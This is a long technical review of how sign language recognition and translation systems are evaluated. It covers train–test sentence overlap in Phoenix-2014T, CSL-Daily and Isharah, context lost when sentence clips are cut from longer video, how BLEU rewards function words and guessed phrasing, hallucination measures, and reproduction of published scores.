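This also explains an apparent disagreement about CSL-Daily. Alkain and colleagues found much less repetition between its training and test sentences than in the weather forecasts, whereas Artiaga and colleagues warn about its repeated sentences. Alkain and colleagues examined the standard split, which largely keeps sentences apart but has the same signers in training and test. Regrouping the clips by signer separates the signers but repeats sentences across the two sets.

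SignEval 2026, a public competition in continuous sign language recognition, had separate tasks for new signers and new sentences (Hasanaath, Mineo and colleagues, 2026, *SignEval 2026 Challenges Results*). Both tasks used the Isharah dataset, and teams received the positions of 86 points on the hands, upper body and lips instead of the videos.

| | New signers | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Training clips | 19,500 | 20,900 |
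| Test clips | 7,800 | 550 |
| Best word error rate | 5.68% | 27.35% |
| Organisers' baseline | 20.12% | 80.31% |

TEMPO, the team with the best result on new signers, had an error rate of 39.73 percent on new sentences. Another team's error rate rose from 9.41 percent on new signers to 73.23 percent on new sentences.

The error rate of 5.68 percent on new signers in Isharah shows that systems can recognise a known list of sentences when new people sign them. An expert first recorded some 2,000 sentences, and the other signers watched these recordings and filmed themselves copying them at home on their phones. If someone changed the order of the signs or left one out, the makers sent the video back or glossed it separately. A test clip of a new signer is therefore usually another performance of a sentence that appears about a dozen times in the training data. Recognising a known list of sentences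 is useful for, say, a fixed set of questions at a pharmacy counter, but it is much easier than following a conversation.

The result for new sentences is closer to ordinary use, but it still overstates how well a system would perform there. The test sentences recombine signs from the training data, and Hasanaath and colleagues do not require the signers to be new. The test sentences may also lack variety. In the version of this test that Alyami and colleagues published with the corpus, the 750 test clips contain only 50 different sentences.

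Translation scores on Isharah need the same caution. GFSLT-VLP reached a BLEU-4 of 30.2 on new signers in Isharah, compared with an average of 10.53 on new signers in the weather forecasts. The two scores are for different languages, but the repeated sentences are the most likely reason for most of the gap. Alyami and colleagues noticed that both translation systems they tried tended to return whole sentences from the training data, even when those sentences were wrong.

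### Sentences that are almost the same

Repetition is harder to see when the sentences are similar but not identical, as in weather forecasts. Alkain and colleagues measured it with a score they call training-likeness. For a test sentence s and the set T of all training sentences, it is

training-likeness(s) = max sim(s, t), over all t in T

where sim compares two sentences character by character and gives 100 if they are identical. In other words, a program finds the training sentence closest to the test sentence and reports how close it is. One test sentence says that the wind will be light to moderate, and fresh by the sea. The training set has the same sentence with a different German word for "sea", which gives a score of 91.4.

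The average training-likeness score of the test sentences is 78.2 for Phoenix-2014T, 63.5 for LSE-Health and 46.7 for CSL-Daily. These averages are only roughly comparable because the score depends on the language of the text. About 5 percent of the Phoenix-2014T test sentences occur word for word in training. Alkain and colleagues sorted the test sentences by training-likeness, divided them into quarters and computed BLEU for each quarter. TwoStream-SLT, the second system here, learned from glosses as well as text.

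| System and benchmark | Least like training | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most like training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP, Phoenix-2014T | 4.6 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 56.0 |
| TwoStream-SLT, Phoenix-2014T | 10.3 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 62.5 |
| GFSLT-VLP, CSL-Daily | 4.0 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 22.2 |
| TwoStream-SLT, CSL-Daily | 15.3 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 38.9 |

In these experiments, GFSLT-VLP scored 20.27 overall on the German Sign Language weather forecasts, almost twice its 10.98 on the Chinese Sign Language dataset CSL-Daily. Nearly all of this difference comes from sentences that resemble the training data. On the least familiar quarter of each test, the scores were 4.6 and 4.0.

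Sixteen percent of GFSLT-VLP's translations of the weather clips are exact copies of training sentences, about three times the share among the reference translations. On LSE-Health, an equally small corpus with more varied material, more than a quarter are copies, and the system's overall BLEU is 4.3. The system seems to copy training sentences when it fails to interpret the signing. In the weather forecasts, a copied sentence has a fair chance of being nearly right.

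Ranum and colleagues repeated the analysis with six systems. BLEU-4 averages 52.5 on the 31 Phoenix-2014T test references that occur verbatim in training and 21.4 on the rest. Part of this gap comes from length, since the copied sentences average 5.8 words and those most similar to them average 12.5. Leaving out the exact copies would lower the overall average by only about 1.5 points, because they make up 31 of the 641 test sentences.

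The near copies matter more. Ranum and colleagues compared sentences of equal length and measured how much BLEU-4 rises with each extra point of similarity to the training data. For most similarity scores below 80, the gain per point was about 3.9 percent of a system's average score. Among the sentences most similar to the training data, it was 32 percent. On the least similar tenth of the test set, the systems scored 12.3 percent of what they scored on the whole test set, which is less than three BLEU points. On CSL-Daily, the figure was 32.1 percent.

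Forecasters greet their viewers in the same words every night, and the test clips are different videos from the training clips, so Alkain and colleagues do not call the repeated sentences contamination. A system built to translate weather forecasts deserves credit for getting the greeting right. But papers use the score as evidence of how well a system translates sign language in general, and a correct greeting is very weak evidence of that ability. A high score on familiar sentences is also weak evidence that a system reads the signing, since several systems keep most of their BLEU score when researchers mask the signer's hands.

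Test sentences repeat training sentences in more varied material too. *Open-Domain Sign Language Translation Learned from Online Video* (2022) introduced OpenASL, a collection of 288 hours of online news and video blogs. It reports that 103 of the 976 test sentences duplicate training sentences. BLEU-4 on those duplicates was 72.91.

### What a sound split costs

To test whether a system can translate a new signer, the test set needs signers and sentences that do not appear in the training data, and it should also exclude near copies of training sentences. It needs several new signers, because GFSLT-VLP's score ranged from 3.59 to 17.30 depending on the interpreter. The individual signs in the test should still occur in the training data, or the system will fail because it hasn't learned them.

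Keeping both signers and sentences separate between the training and test sets uses up data quickly. Suppose ten people each sign the same 1,000 sentences, producing 10,000 clips. Setting aside two people and 200 sentences for testing gives 2 × 200 = 400 test clips and 8 × 800 = 6,400 training clips. The other 3,200 clips can't go in either set because they show a test signer with a training sentence or a training signer with a test sentence. This excludes nearly a third of the recordings, even before any clips are set aside for choosing between versions of the system.

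Broadcast sentences seldom repeat exactly, so less data is wasted, but broadcast collections often have too few signers. A Hong Kong collection of television news has 16 hours and two signers, so testing on a new signer would mean training on only one person. A Swiss German collection has 437 hours and four signers. Clips can also be unevenly divided among signers. CSL-Daily has ten signers, but one of them made 7,391 of the clips, and holding that person out removes more than a third of the collection.

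Vocabulary is the other difficulty. *LSA-T* (2022) introduced a collection of Argentinian Sign Language with about 21 hours of online video and 103 signers. Its split deliberately puts clips from the same video in both training and test so that the two sets share topics and words, yet 59 percent of the test sentences still contain a word that never occurs in training. Keeping whole videos apart would probably have raised that figure, and scores might have been too close to zero to compare systems. The split is reasonable for 21 hours of video, but because the test shows the same people, in the same setting, talking about the same things as in training, the score doesn't measure how well a system would do with someone new.

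Recording more people is the obvious remedy, and Isharah shows that this can be done without a studio. Recruiting signers is harder in a small community. Their faces identify them, so each must consent to publication, and Alkain and colleagues note that blurring the face removes information that translation needs. Having signers copy a reference video, as in Isharah, keeps glossing affordable but removes much of the variation between people that a test on new signers should include.

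Folds make better use of the data because every clip serves as a test clip once, but they take more computing time. On the weather forecasts, GFSLT-VLP and SignCL each took six or seven days per fold on one graphics processor, or about two months for all nine folds. CSL-Daily took about 14 days per fold, and Artiaga and colleagues ran out of computing resources before finishing SignCL.

Alkain and colleagues suggest training first on large collections from the web and then on a small, carefully made one. If that works across sign languages, a small community could keep more of its own recordings for testing. But they caution that transfer between sign languages is not straightforward, so planning a corpus around it would be risky.

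Some improvements to evaluation need no new recordings. Artiaga and colleagues recommend publishing scores for both familiar and new signers, and the share of test sentences that also appear in the training data. Sorting the existing test sentences by similarity to the training sentences takes a short program and no retraining. For GFSLT-VLP on LSE-Health, the four quarters, from least to most similar, score 2.5, 2.3, 2.8 and 8.3, so the system fails on nearly everything but does slightly better on sentences that closely resemble those in training.

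## Sentence clips cut from longer signing

Most of the large corpora began as long recordings, such as television programmes or cooking lessons. To make test items, corpus makers cut the video at the start and end times of its spoken-language captions, and each clip's caption becomes the reference translation. The system translates each clip without seeing the rest of the recording. Tanzer and colleagues trace this format to the 2018 paper that introduced the German weather benchmark, which reused single-sentence recognition clips. The makers of later corpora kept the format even when they had whole recordings.

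### Where the cuts fall

Captions on interpreted television are timed to the speech, and the interpreter signs a little later. *Aligning Subtitles in Sign Language Videos* (Bull, Afouras and colleagues, 2021) measured an average lag of 3.2 seconds on British television. The lag varies from one caption to the next, so moving every caption by 3.2 seconds isn't enough to align them with the signing. The interpreter may also spend more or less time on a sentence than the speaker did, sign phrases in a different order, or skip a caption. Signers mark the ends of sentences with signals such as pauses, head movements or lowered hands. But a program that looked only for these signals was poor at locating captions, because a caption often doesn't correspond to one complete signed sentence.

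*Segment, Embed, and Align* compares the original timing of captions with the timing set by human annotators. A caption counted as well placed if the two time spans overlapped for at least half of the total time they covered. In BOBSL, a collection of British television, about 14 percent of the original captions were well placed. Shifting every caption by the usual lag raised this to 45 percent, and the best automatic method reached 66 percent. The corresponding figures for How2Sign were 33, 36 and 40 percent.

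An expert takes 10 to 15 hours to align the captions for one hour of video by hand. At 40 dollars an hour, the rate in one Swiss project, aligning the 1,467 hours of BOBSL this way would cost roughly 590,000 to 880,000 dollars. BOBSL's test sentences have hand-aligned captions, but software aligned the captions in its training data.

How2Sign realigned its captions by hand, but Tanzer and colleagues still found that 5 percent of the clips they sampled did not contain the relevant signing at all. Others lacked part of the sentence or included some of the next one. A signed sentence usually starts on the face before the hands, so a cut at the first hand movement loses the beginning of the facial expression, and an earlier cut includes the last handshape of the previous sentence.

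### What the cut removes

Signers may point back to a place they assigned to someone several sentences earlier. If the clip starts after that assignment, the translator has to guess between "she" and "he". Verbs such as GIVE, which move between these places, cause the same problem.

In *What's the Point?*, Ranum, Hadfield and Bowden (2026) found that pointing makes up 10 to 16 percent of signs in three British and German collections. They also tested a recognition system on six hours of BSL television, where the standard scoring leaves out most pointing signs. When they put 3,200 of these back, the system's error rate on pointing was 98.4 percent, but its overall error rate rose only from 69.5 to 70.5 percent. Adding a module that detects pointing and records who or what the signer has pointed to cut the error rate on pointing to about 64 percent, with slightly more errors on other signs.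 For most of the pointing signs, any pointing word, such as "she" or "there", counted as correct, so the lower rate doesn't show that the system identified who or what the signer meant.

Classifiers also depend on context. In one How2Sign clip, the signer moves a fist back and forth while holding out the other arm and tilting its hand. The fist is holding a joystick, the arm is an aeroplane's wing, and the tilting hand is a flap on the wing. Someone who has watched the earlier part of the lesson knows this, but without that context the clip could show many other things.

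When signers report a conversation, they often turn the body and act out each speaker, without needing to sign "he said". Linguists call this role shift. Each speaker's turn is a sentence, so it becomes a separate clip, and a viewer watching one clip may not realise that the signer is playing a character, or know which one.

Signers also shorten words they have already spelled. In a cooking lesson, the first "basil" is fairly clear, but in a later test clip the signer forms several of its letters at once, and a viewer without context could see a Y, an X or a T. Another signer introduced a trading card called "Whalebone Glider" and from then on spelled only WG. Deaf Americans have name signs, which signers often introduce by spelling the person's name once. After signing YESTERDAY, a signer need not mark the past again until they talk about a different time.

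### The How2Sign human baseline

Tanzer and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving people the same task as the systems. They drew 102 clips at random from the How2Sign test set, taking at most one per lesson and never a lesson's first clip. The translators were two of the researchers, both Deaf and fluent in ASL and English. Each translated about half of the clips and could replay them or slow them down.

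For each clip they wrote up to four translations, with more context each time. The reference captions supplied the English text.

| What the translator had | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| The clip alone | 19.8 | 56.6 |
| Also the previous clip | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| Also the English caption of the previous clip | 21.1 | 59.4 |
| Also all earlier English captions | 21.5 | 59.5 |

In 34 of 102 clips (33.3 percent), the translators missed key parts at first but understood them once they had more context. Classifiers with unclear meanings contributed to 47 percent of these failures, and missing pronouns or tense to 38 percent. Rapid fingerspelling contributed to 26 percent, acronyms to 9 percent, and ambiguous signs and dialectal signs to 6 percent each. Some clips had more than one cause. A few other clips stayed unclear in all four conditions because the explanation came later in the lesson.

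The results differed enormously between the five interpreters in the test videos.

| Interpreter | Clips that needed context | BLEU, clip alone | BLEU, all context | BLEURT, clip alone | BLEURT, all context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.3% | 5.2 | 6.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| B | 14.3% | 18.4 | 21.0 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| C | 44.0% | 7.4 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| D | 13.6% | 39.5 | 41.1 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| E | 26.9% | 19.4 | 20.7 | 59.7 | 61.8 |

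The translators also rated how natural the ASL was, from 0 to 2. Interpreter A got 1.93 and Interpreter D got 0.64. D signed nearly word-for-word English, so translating it required little more than naming the signs in order, and D's mouthing sometimes revealed the sentence. A test set with more interpreters like D would produce higher translation scores, but it would be a worse measure of how well a system understands Deaf people.

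This is a small study, and the translators knew its purpose and were not professionals. Leaving out opening clips also slightly overstates the need for context. On the other hand, How2Sign consists of instructions, mostly in the first and second person, and the sample had no role shift or pointing to absent people. Stories would probably need more context.

If a third of the clips are unclear to fluent signers, those clips don't test a system fairly. A system that correctly mentions the joystick from the clip alone has guessed, perhaps from patterns in the English captions. Training on such clips also teaches systems to guess. When a clip shows only a name sign and its caption gives the full name, the system can reduce its training error only by producing a name that the video doesn't support. The average score is a poor guide to how many items have this problem, since BLEU rose by only 1.7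 points once the translators understood the clips that had been unclear to them.

The other consequence is that human translators score far below 100. Fluent signers who understood two thirds of the clips without help scored only 19.8, partly because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Systems have since passed that mark. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports 24.6 BLEU and 58.7 BLEURT on the How2Sign test set. Jang, Chung and colleagues point out that the human figures come from a small subset that does not fully represent the test set. The system also had two advantages over the translators' first attempt. It saw 20 seconds of video centred on the target sentence, while the median How2Sign clip lasts 5.3 seconds. It had also trained on How2Sign captions, so it could learn their phrasing. The result is an advance on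 earlier systems, but I wouldn't take it as evidence that the system understands ASL better than the two Deaf translators did.

### Why researchers still use clips

Clips take much less computing than full videos. The usual kind of neural network compares every moment of the input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A ten-minute video is 30 times as long as a 20-second clip and needs 900 times as many comparisons. Clips also make scoring simple, because each output has one reference. If a system returned a page of text for a whole lesson, testers would first have to match each output sentence to a caption. Researchers have used clips since 2018, so they can also compare new results with old ones.

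Tanzer and colleagues see little harm in using clips for continuous recognition, where a system has to name the signs but need not know what they refer to. Translation between spoken languages also works largely sentence by sentence, although context helps there too. In a 2015 study that they cite, people translating short English dialogues into Japanese were correct 18 percentage points more often when they had the whole dialogue. Researchers in that field long lacked collections of whole documents to train on. Sign language researchers have less reason to work from isolated sentences, since nearly all their corpora started as continuous recordings.

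### Adding context to the input

An easy way to add context is to give the system the preceding text. *Is Context all you Need?* (2023) presented an early model that did this, along with using signs spotted automatically in the video. But it took the preceding text from the reference captions, which a system in real use would not have.

In *Lost in Translation, Found in Context*, Jang, Raajesh and colleagues (2025) gave their model its own translation of the previous sentence as context. On BOBSL this raised BLEURT from 37.8 to 38.9, and the correct previous caption would have raised it to 40.5. Adding automatic sign labels and keywords for the picture behind the interpreter to the model's own translation brought the score to 40.3. On How2Sign, which has no background programme, the previous translation and the sign labels together raised BLEU from 11.8 to 12.7. Mistakes in one sentence can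 carry over into the next, and the model still often missed negation and struggled with pointing and fingerspelling.

Testers can't easily tell what the model gets from the context. In one BOBSL example, the interpreter never signed "jellyfish", so the model could supply the word only from context. A human interpreter would do the same, but a model can also score higher just by learning the topic, a possibility Tanzer and colleagues raised about the 2023 model. Testers could check by replacing the preceding text with text from another programme on the same topic. If the score stayed the same, the model would be using the topic and not working out who or what the signer meant.

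Longer video windows reduce the dependence on exact cuts. In *FLEURS-ASL*, Tanzer (2024) trained a model on random stretches of online video up to 34 seconds long, with earlier captions as extra input. The test set consists of short Wikipedia articles that five Certified Deaf Interpreters signed after careful preparation. On single sentences the model scored 3.7 BLEU, against 2.9 for a model trained on caption clips, and adding the preceding text raised this to 3.9. Jang, Chung and colleagues later used a 20-second window, along with other changes, and scored 6.8 on BOBSL, where the model with all the context cues had scored 3.3. Their ablations don't isolate the window, so better visual processing may explain most of the gain.

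### Translating without given boundaries

Clip benchmarks also give the system the start and end of each sentence, which nobody marks in a live conversation. In *ReSCUE*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They assembled How2Sign-Long, whose videos average 14 sentences each, and CSL-Story, a set of fairy tales in Chinese Sign Language that average 63. Uni-Sign, a strong model trained on clips, scored 15.59 BLEU on How2Sign-Long with the correct boundaries and 0.51 on the uncut video. On CSL-Story, its score fell from 24.80 to 2.10.

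Their own system, ReSCUE, scored 14.71 and 23.64 without being given sentence boundaries. It trained on incomplete sentences, pauses and pairs of sentences as well as ordinary clips. As video arrives, it keeps retranslating everything since the last sentence ended. Once a full stop or similar mark stays in place, it fixes that sentence, discards its video and starts on the next. This nearly solves sentence finding on these two sets. But each translation depends only on the video still in memory, so if a signer spells "basil" clearly in one sentence, the system can't refer back to that spelling in later ones.

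Translation is harder to score when a system must also find the sentences. In *From Clips to Streams*, Dang, Shen and colleagues (2026) present StreamSLST, which finds and translates sentences in 15-second windows. They score a sentence's translation only if the sentence's predicted time span overlaps the annotated one by more than a set threshold, and they average the scores over four thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. On weather clips joined into longer videos, StreamSLST's average BLEU was 8.16, compared with 3.08 for a version that used the annotated boundaries in both training and translation. They conclude that StreamSLST learned time spans that were wider than the annotated ones and better suited to translation.

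I doubt the gap is that large. At the strictest threshold the system scored 18.27, but it matched very few sentences (its F1 score for finding them was 6.39 out of 100). At the loosest threshold, where F1 was 83.14, BLEU was 3.83, not far above 3.08. On How2Sign, BLEU was 1.33 at the loosest threshold, below the 1.51 of the version with annotated boundaries. A system can raise this kind of average by doing well on a few easy sentences, so reports should give the number of matched sentences alongside the score.

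As an alternative to scoring sentence clips, Tanzer's *FLEURS-ASL* scores a whole article at once. The model scored 4.0 BLEU on whole articles, while a native Deaf signer scored 13.5 on whole articles and 13.0 on single sentences. BLEURT is not meant for such long texts. For output with timestamps, Tanzer used timed BLEU, which estimates when each character of the output occurs and compares the text with the captions for the same stretch of video. To keep sentence-level scoring possible, the interpreters had to preserve the order of the English sentences, which limited how freely they could organise a story in ASL.

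BLEU does not become more sensitive to a wrong pronoun when outputs are longer. Researchers on written translation have built separate tests for this, in which a system ranks translations that differ in one detail, and only the context shows which is right. A signed version could use a clip in which the signer gives a mother a place on the left and points there in a later sentence. The system would then choose between "she" and "he" in the translation.

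## What BLEU rewards in sign language translation

BLEU gives a wrong pronoun the same weight as any other wrong word, because it only counts the word sequences an output shares with the reference. Kishore Papineni and colleagues published it in 2002, and most sign language papers still use it to show that one system is better than another.

### The formula

BLEU-4 = BP × exp(¼ Σ ln pₙ), with n running from 1 to 4

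The term pₙ is a precision, the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. BLEU computes it for sequences of one to four words. Each sequence earns credit at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so if the reference contains "rain" once, the output "rain rain rain" gets credit for only one "rain".

The logarithms and the exponential give the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, a kind of average that is zero if any of the four is zero.

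BP, the brevity penalty, prevents a system from scoring 100 by returning only four words it was sure of. BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "tomorrow it will rain in the north and in the west". Here are three possible outputs:

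| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow it will rain in the south and in the east | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1 | 58.8 |
| tomorrow it will rain in north and in west | 9/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.80 | 49.2 |
| the north and west will get rain tomorrow | 7/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0.69 | 0 |

The highest-scoring output gets both places wrong. Leaving out "the" twice lowers the score more than putting the rain in the wrong half of the country. The last output is a correct translation in good English, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is zero, which makes the score zero.

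Exponential smoothing, a common way to avoid the zero, counts the missing four-word match as half a match, which raises the last output's score to 17.5. On a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches from all the sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a four-word match doesn't make the overall score zero. But the wrong forecast still adds three four-word matches to the total, and the correct one adds none.

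### Hiding the hands and face

A system could therefore earn BLEU points by producing typical forecast sentences without understanding much of the signing. Ranum and colleagues tested how much this happens by damaging the test videos of the German weather forecasts (Phoenix-2014T) and CSL-Daily. They ran six trained systems on these videos without retraining them. Five are gloss-free: GFSLT-VLP, SignCL, FLa-LLM, C2RL and CiCo. The sixth, SingleStream, is a simpler version of TwoStream-SLT and was trained on glosses as well as text.

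They damaged the videos in three ways:

- Masking: a program traced the signer's hands, face or both in every frame and painted over them.
- Shuffling: the frames of each clip appeared in random order.
- Noise: random numbers with the same average and spread replaced what the system had extracted from the video. For SingleStream, the noise replaced the pixels.

With the hands masked, GFSLT-VLP, SignCL and CiCo kept 80 to 83 percent of their BLEU-4 on the weather forecasts. With the face masked, the six systems kept 53 to 68 percent on the forecasts and 63 to 86 percent on CSL-Daily. With both masked, the five gloss-free systems averaged 7.3 points on the forecasts, about a third of their average on the unmasked videos. With noise, every system scored 1.2 points or less.

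On undamaged videos, all six systems score between 21.1 and 23.6, a range of 2.5 points. When a system can't see the hands or face, it still scores about three times that range. Ranum and colleagues conclude that a gain in BLEU-4 is not, on its own, evidence that a system understands signing better.

That conclusion is sound, but their description of the 7.3 points as what a model scores "while reading none of the signing" is an overstatement. If the points came entirely from knowledge of German forecasts, the systems should have kept them when the video was noise, but they kept almost none. The masked videos must still contain useful information. The arms remain visible, and a mask that follows the outline of a hand can reveal the handshape. Ranum and colleagues noticed this and repeated the test with rectangular masks, which lowered the scores by roughly another ten percent of their original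 values. That would leave about 5 points, still twice the difference between the systems.

Testing with noise has its own problem, because the decoder, the part of the system that writes the sentence, is never trained on random input and may produce text worse than a sensible guess. Reporting the BLEU score for returning the same typical forecast for every clip would also help, because it would show how many points a system can earn without any video.

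The shuffled videos are also ambiguous. Shuffling destroys the movement and order of the signs, but each handshape remains in some frame. A system that can pick out RAIN and NORTH from still images has recognised part of the signing, even if it fills in the rest of the sentence from memory. Scores on shuffled videos were still several times higher than scores on noise.

### Points for "in" and "the"

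Function words, such as "in", "the" and "and", hold a sentence together. Signers have little need for many of them. Ranum and colleagues calculated how much of BLEU-4 comes from these words. They gave each matching sequence one unit of credit, split equally among its words, so if "rain in the" matches, each word gets a third of a unit. They then added up the credit for each type of word.

In the forecast that names the wrong places, 24 sequences match the reference. "Will", "and", and both uses of "in" and "the" account for 15 of the 24 units, or 62.5 percent, and "tomorrow", "it" and "rain" account for the other nine.

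Across the six systems, function words account for 37 percent of BLEU-4 on both benchmarks. On the weather forecasts, this is about 8 points. German adpositions such as "in" and "from" contribute 3.65 of those points, although they are rare in the glosses. Ranum and colleagues counted pronouns as content words because signers express them by pointing. Counting them as function words would raise the share to 42 percent on the forecasts and nearly 50 percent on CSL-Daily.

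Function words make up about a third of the words in the test references for the German forecasts, so BLEU favours them less than the 37 percent figure might suggest. But they are easy to guess, because the ten most common account for 76 percent of all function words in the German references, while the ten most common content words account for only 19 percent of content words. When noise replaced the video, the systems produced 69 percent as many correct function words as before, but only 7 to 16 percent as many correct content words.

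A system can't earn these 8 points from function words alone, though. The systems that received noise still produced plenty of correct function words, but their BLEU-4 was close to zero. Four-word sequences usually contain a content word, so a system has to get some content words right before "in the" adds much to its score. Once a system has recognised a few signs, function words raise its score further, and a better knowledge of German can increase that gain without any improvement in reading the signs.

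### How a decoder guesses a forecast

A translation system has an encoder, which turns the video into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers and the words it has already written to write the sentence one word at a time. Training penalizes the decoder whenever it gives the next word of the reference a low probability. The decoder can reduce this penalty by making better use of the video or by learning the usual wording of weather forecasts.

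Learning how forecasters talk is often easier than learning to translate the signing. After "the wind blows light to", the next word is probably "moderate". The vocabulary is also small, and the 7,096 training sentences contain all but 59 of the 1,001 different German words in the test references. GFSLT-VLP also pretrains its decoder to restore German sentences with missing words, which requires no signing. This is a sensible way to get fluent German from a small corpus, but it also makes the decoder better at guessing words without the signing.

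A system that recognised only TOMORROW and RAIN could therefore write "tomorrow it will rain in the" and complete the sentence with two common places. If both places were wrong, its BLEU score would be 58.8, as in the worked example.

A human translator who has not studied the broadcasts lacks this advantage. Czehmann, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *A Sacred Bird Called the Phoenix*, asked a deaf signer to translate all 642 test videos without seeing the German text or the glosses. The work took 55 hours. The signer was highly confident about 462 of the translations, and these scored 14.8 BLEU against the official references. Czehmann and colleagues then scored four systems on the same 462 clips against the official references, the signer's translations, or both.

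| Translator | Official reference | Signer's translation as reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 30.26 | 13.39 | 34.89 |
| SEM-SLT | 27.27 | 8.89 | 31.01 |
| SpaMo | 24.87 | 10.59 | 27.91 |
| Signformer | 17.33 | 6.72 | 19.60 |
| Deaf signer | 14.8 | – | – |

Even Signformer, the weakest system, scores higher than the signer against the official references. As with How2Sign, the systems had probably learned the phrasing of the references from their training data. The official references also include things that the interpreters left out.

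The choice of reference also affects the ranking. SEM-SLT is ahead of SpaMo on the official references and behind it on the signer's translations, although the confidence intervals are too wide to confirm either order. All four systems' scores fall by more than half when the reference is a translation of the signing itself. The signer's translations aren't necessarily a better standard than the broadcast text, since they are the work of one person, who learned German Sign Language as a second language. But the size of the drop shows how much published scores depend on matching the presenter's words.

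### Fluent output without support in the video

When a decoder relies on guesses, the result can be a hallucination: fluent text that the video does not support. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, measured how much each word of a translation depends on the video. They ran the decoder with the correct video, with no video and with a video of a different sentence, then compared the probability of the chosen word in each case:

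margin = ln p(word with the correct video) − ln p(word without it)

Hamidullah and colleagues calculated a margin for each word by taking the log of its probability with the correct video and subtracting the log of its probability with no video or with the wrong one, whichever was higher. If "north" has a probability of 0.6 with the correct video and the higher of the other two is 0.1, the margin is ln 6, or about 1.8, so the video made a large difference. If "the" has a probability of 0.9 with the correct video and 0.85 without it, the margin is only 0.06, and the decoder would probably have written "the" anyway. They combined this margin with other signals, such as how much the decoder's internal state changes when the video is removed, into a reliability score for each sentence.

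They compared the reliability scores with the rate of hallucinated content words, adapting a measure called CHAIR from image captioning. Sentences with lower reliability contained more hallucinations. For SpaMo, which is gloss-free, the rank correlation was −0.59 on the weather forecasts and −0.68 on CSL-Daily. For TwoStream-SLT, which was trained with glosses, it was −0.40 and −0.43. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the hallucination rate always fell as reliability rose.) SpaMo also hallucinated more often than TwoStream-SLT, and its predictions changed less when the video changed.

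One test forced both systems to begin a translation with the German words "ab den", meaning "from the". SpaMo continued with a fluent sentence about rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon hours, which was not what the interpreter had signed. TwoStream-SLT abandoned the phrase and described a strong low over the North Sea bringing snow from the next morning, which was closer to the reference. A decoder can also get the first few words wrong by itself, and those words then influence everything after them.

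Hamidullah and colleagues attribute SpaMo's hallucinations to training without glosses. This is plausible, since training with glosses forces a system to connect particular parts of the video with particular signs. But they compared only one system trained with glosses and one trained without, and the two differ in other ways, including the language model that generates the text and the units it generates. Isolating the effect of glosses would require comparing two versions of the same system, one trained with glosses and one without.

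The usefulness of the reliability score as a warning also depends on the system. One measure of this is the probability that the score ranks a translation with a hallucination as riskier than one without, where 0.5 is chance. For TwoStream-SLT, the reliability score reached 0.80 on CSL-Daily and 0.83 on the forecasts, while the best measure based only on the decoder's word probabilities reached 0.73 and 0.64. For SpaMo, the gloss-free system, which hallucinates most, both approaches were between 0.92 and 0.96 and the word probabilities were slightly better, so the simpler measure already works there. The paper's headline accuracy of 97 percent is less informative because, by its count, nearly every translation of CSL-Daily contains a hallucination, and a program that always answered "hallucinated" would do about as well.

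The training data may also teach models to guess. Czehmann and colleagues had a deaf signer compare 307 training sentences with their glosses. In 31.6 percent of cases, the glosses lacked information from the German text, and another 10.7 percent contained errors such as February for August, or seven degrees for minus seven. Some of the missing information may be in the signing but not in the glosses. If the interpreter left it out, training on the sentence teaches the model to guess, as training on badly cut clips does.

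### What a gap on a leaderboard can show

Suppose a new paper reports a BLEU-4 of 23 on the weather forecasts and an older one reported 21.5. The new system may be better at reading signs, or it may write German that is more like a forecast. The difference could also come from better training settings, a different way of computing BLEU, or the choice of test sentences.

Sincan, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*, tried to separate the effects of the methods from the effects of their settings. They implemented the main ideas of several published systems in one codebase, with the same video processing and batch size, and trained each version three times from different random starting points. C2RL, for example, learns to match videos with sentences and to translate at the same time, and CiCo is the version with only the matching part. Ranum and colleagues later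 evaluated the resulting weights with their own scoring program. For SingleStream, they used the weights its developers had released.

| System | Forecasts: published | Forecasts: Sincan | Forecasts: Ranum | CSL-Daily: published | CSL-Daily: Sincan | CSL-Daily: Ranum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 16.2 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
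| FLa-LLM | 23.1 | 19.8 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| CiCo | 24.8 | 23.0 | 23.6 | – | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| C2RL | 26.8 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| SingleStream | 27.6 | – | 23.5 | 25.8 | – | 28.2 |

In the published results, C2RL leads GFSLT-VLP by 5.3 points on the forecasts and by 10.6 on CSL-Daily. Under the common settings used by Sincan and colleagues, C2RL is 0.6 points behind on the forecasts and 1.1 ahead on CSL-Daily.

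The published scores may still be correct. Sincan and colleagues reproduced the systems' central ideas but not every detail, and C2RL's developers, who have not released their code, had used larger batches and a technique against overfitting that the common version lacked. Such details can matter as much as the method a paper is named after. For FLa-LLM, changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and its learning rate raised the score on the forecasts from 19.84 to 21.09, a gain of 1.25 points. CiCo, the best method in the comparison, beat GFSLT-VLP by 0.98 points.

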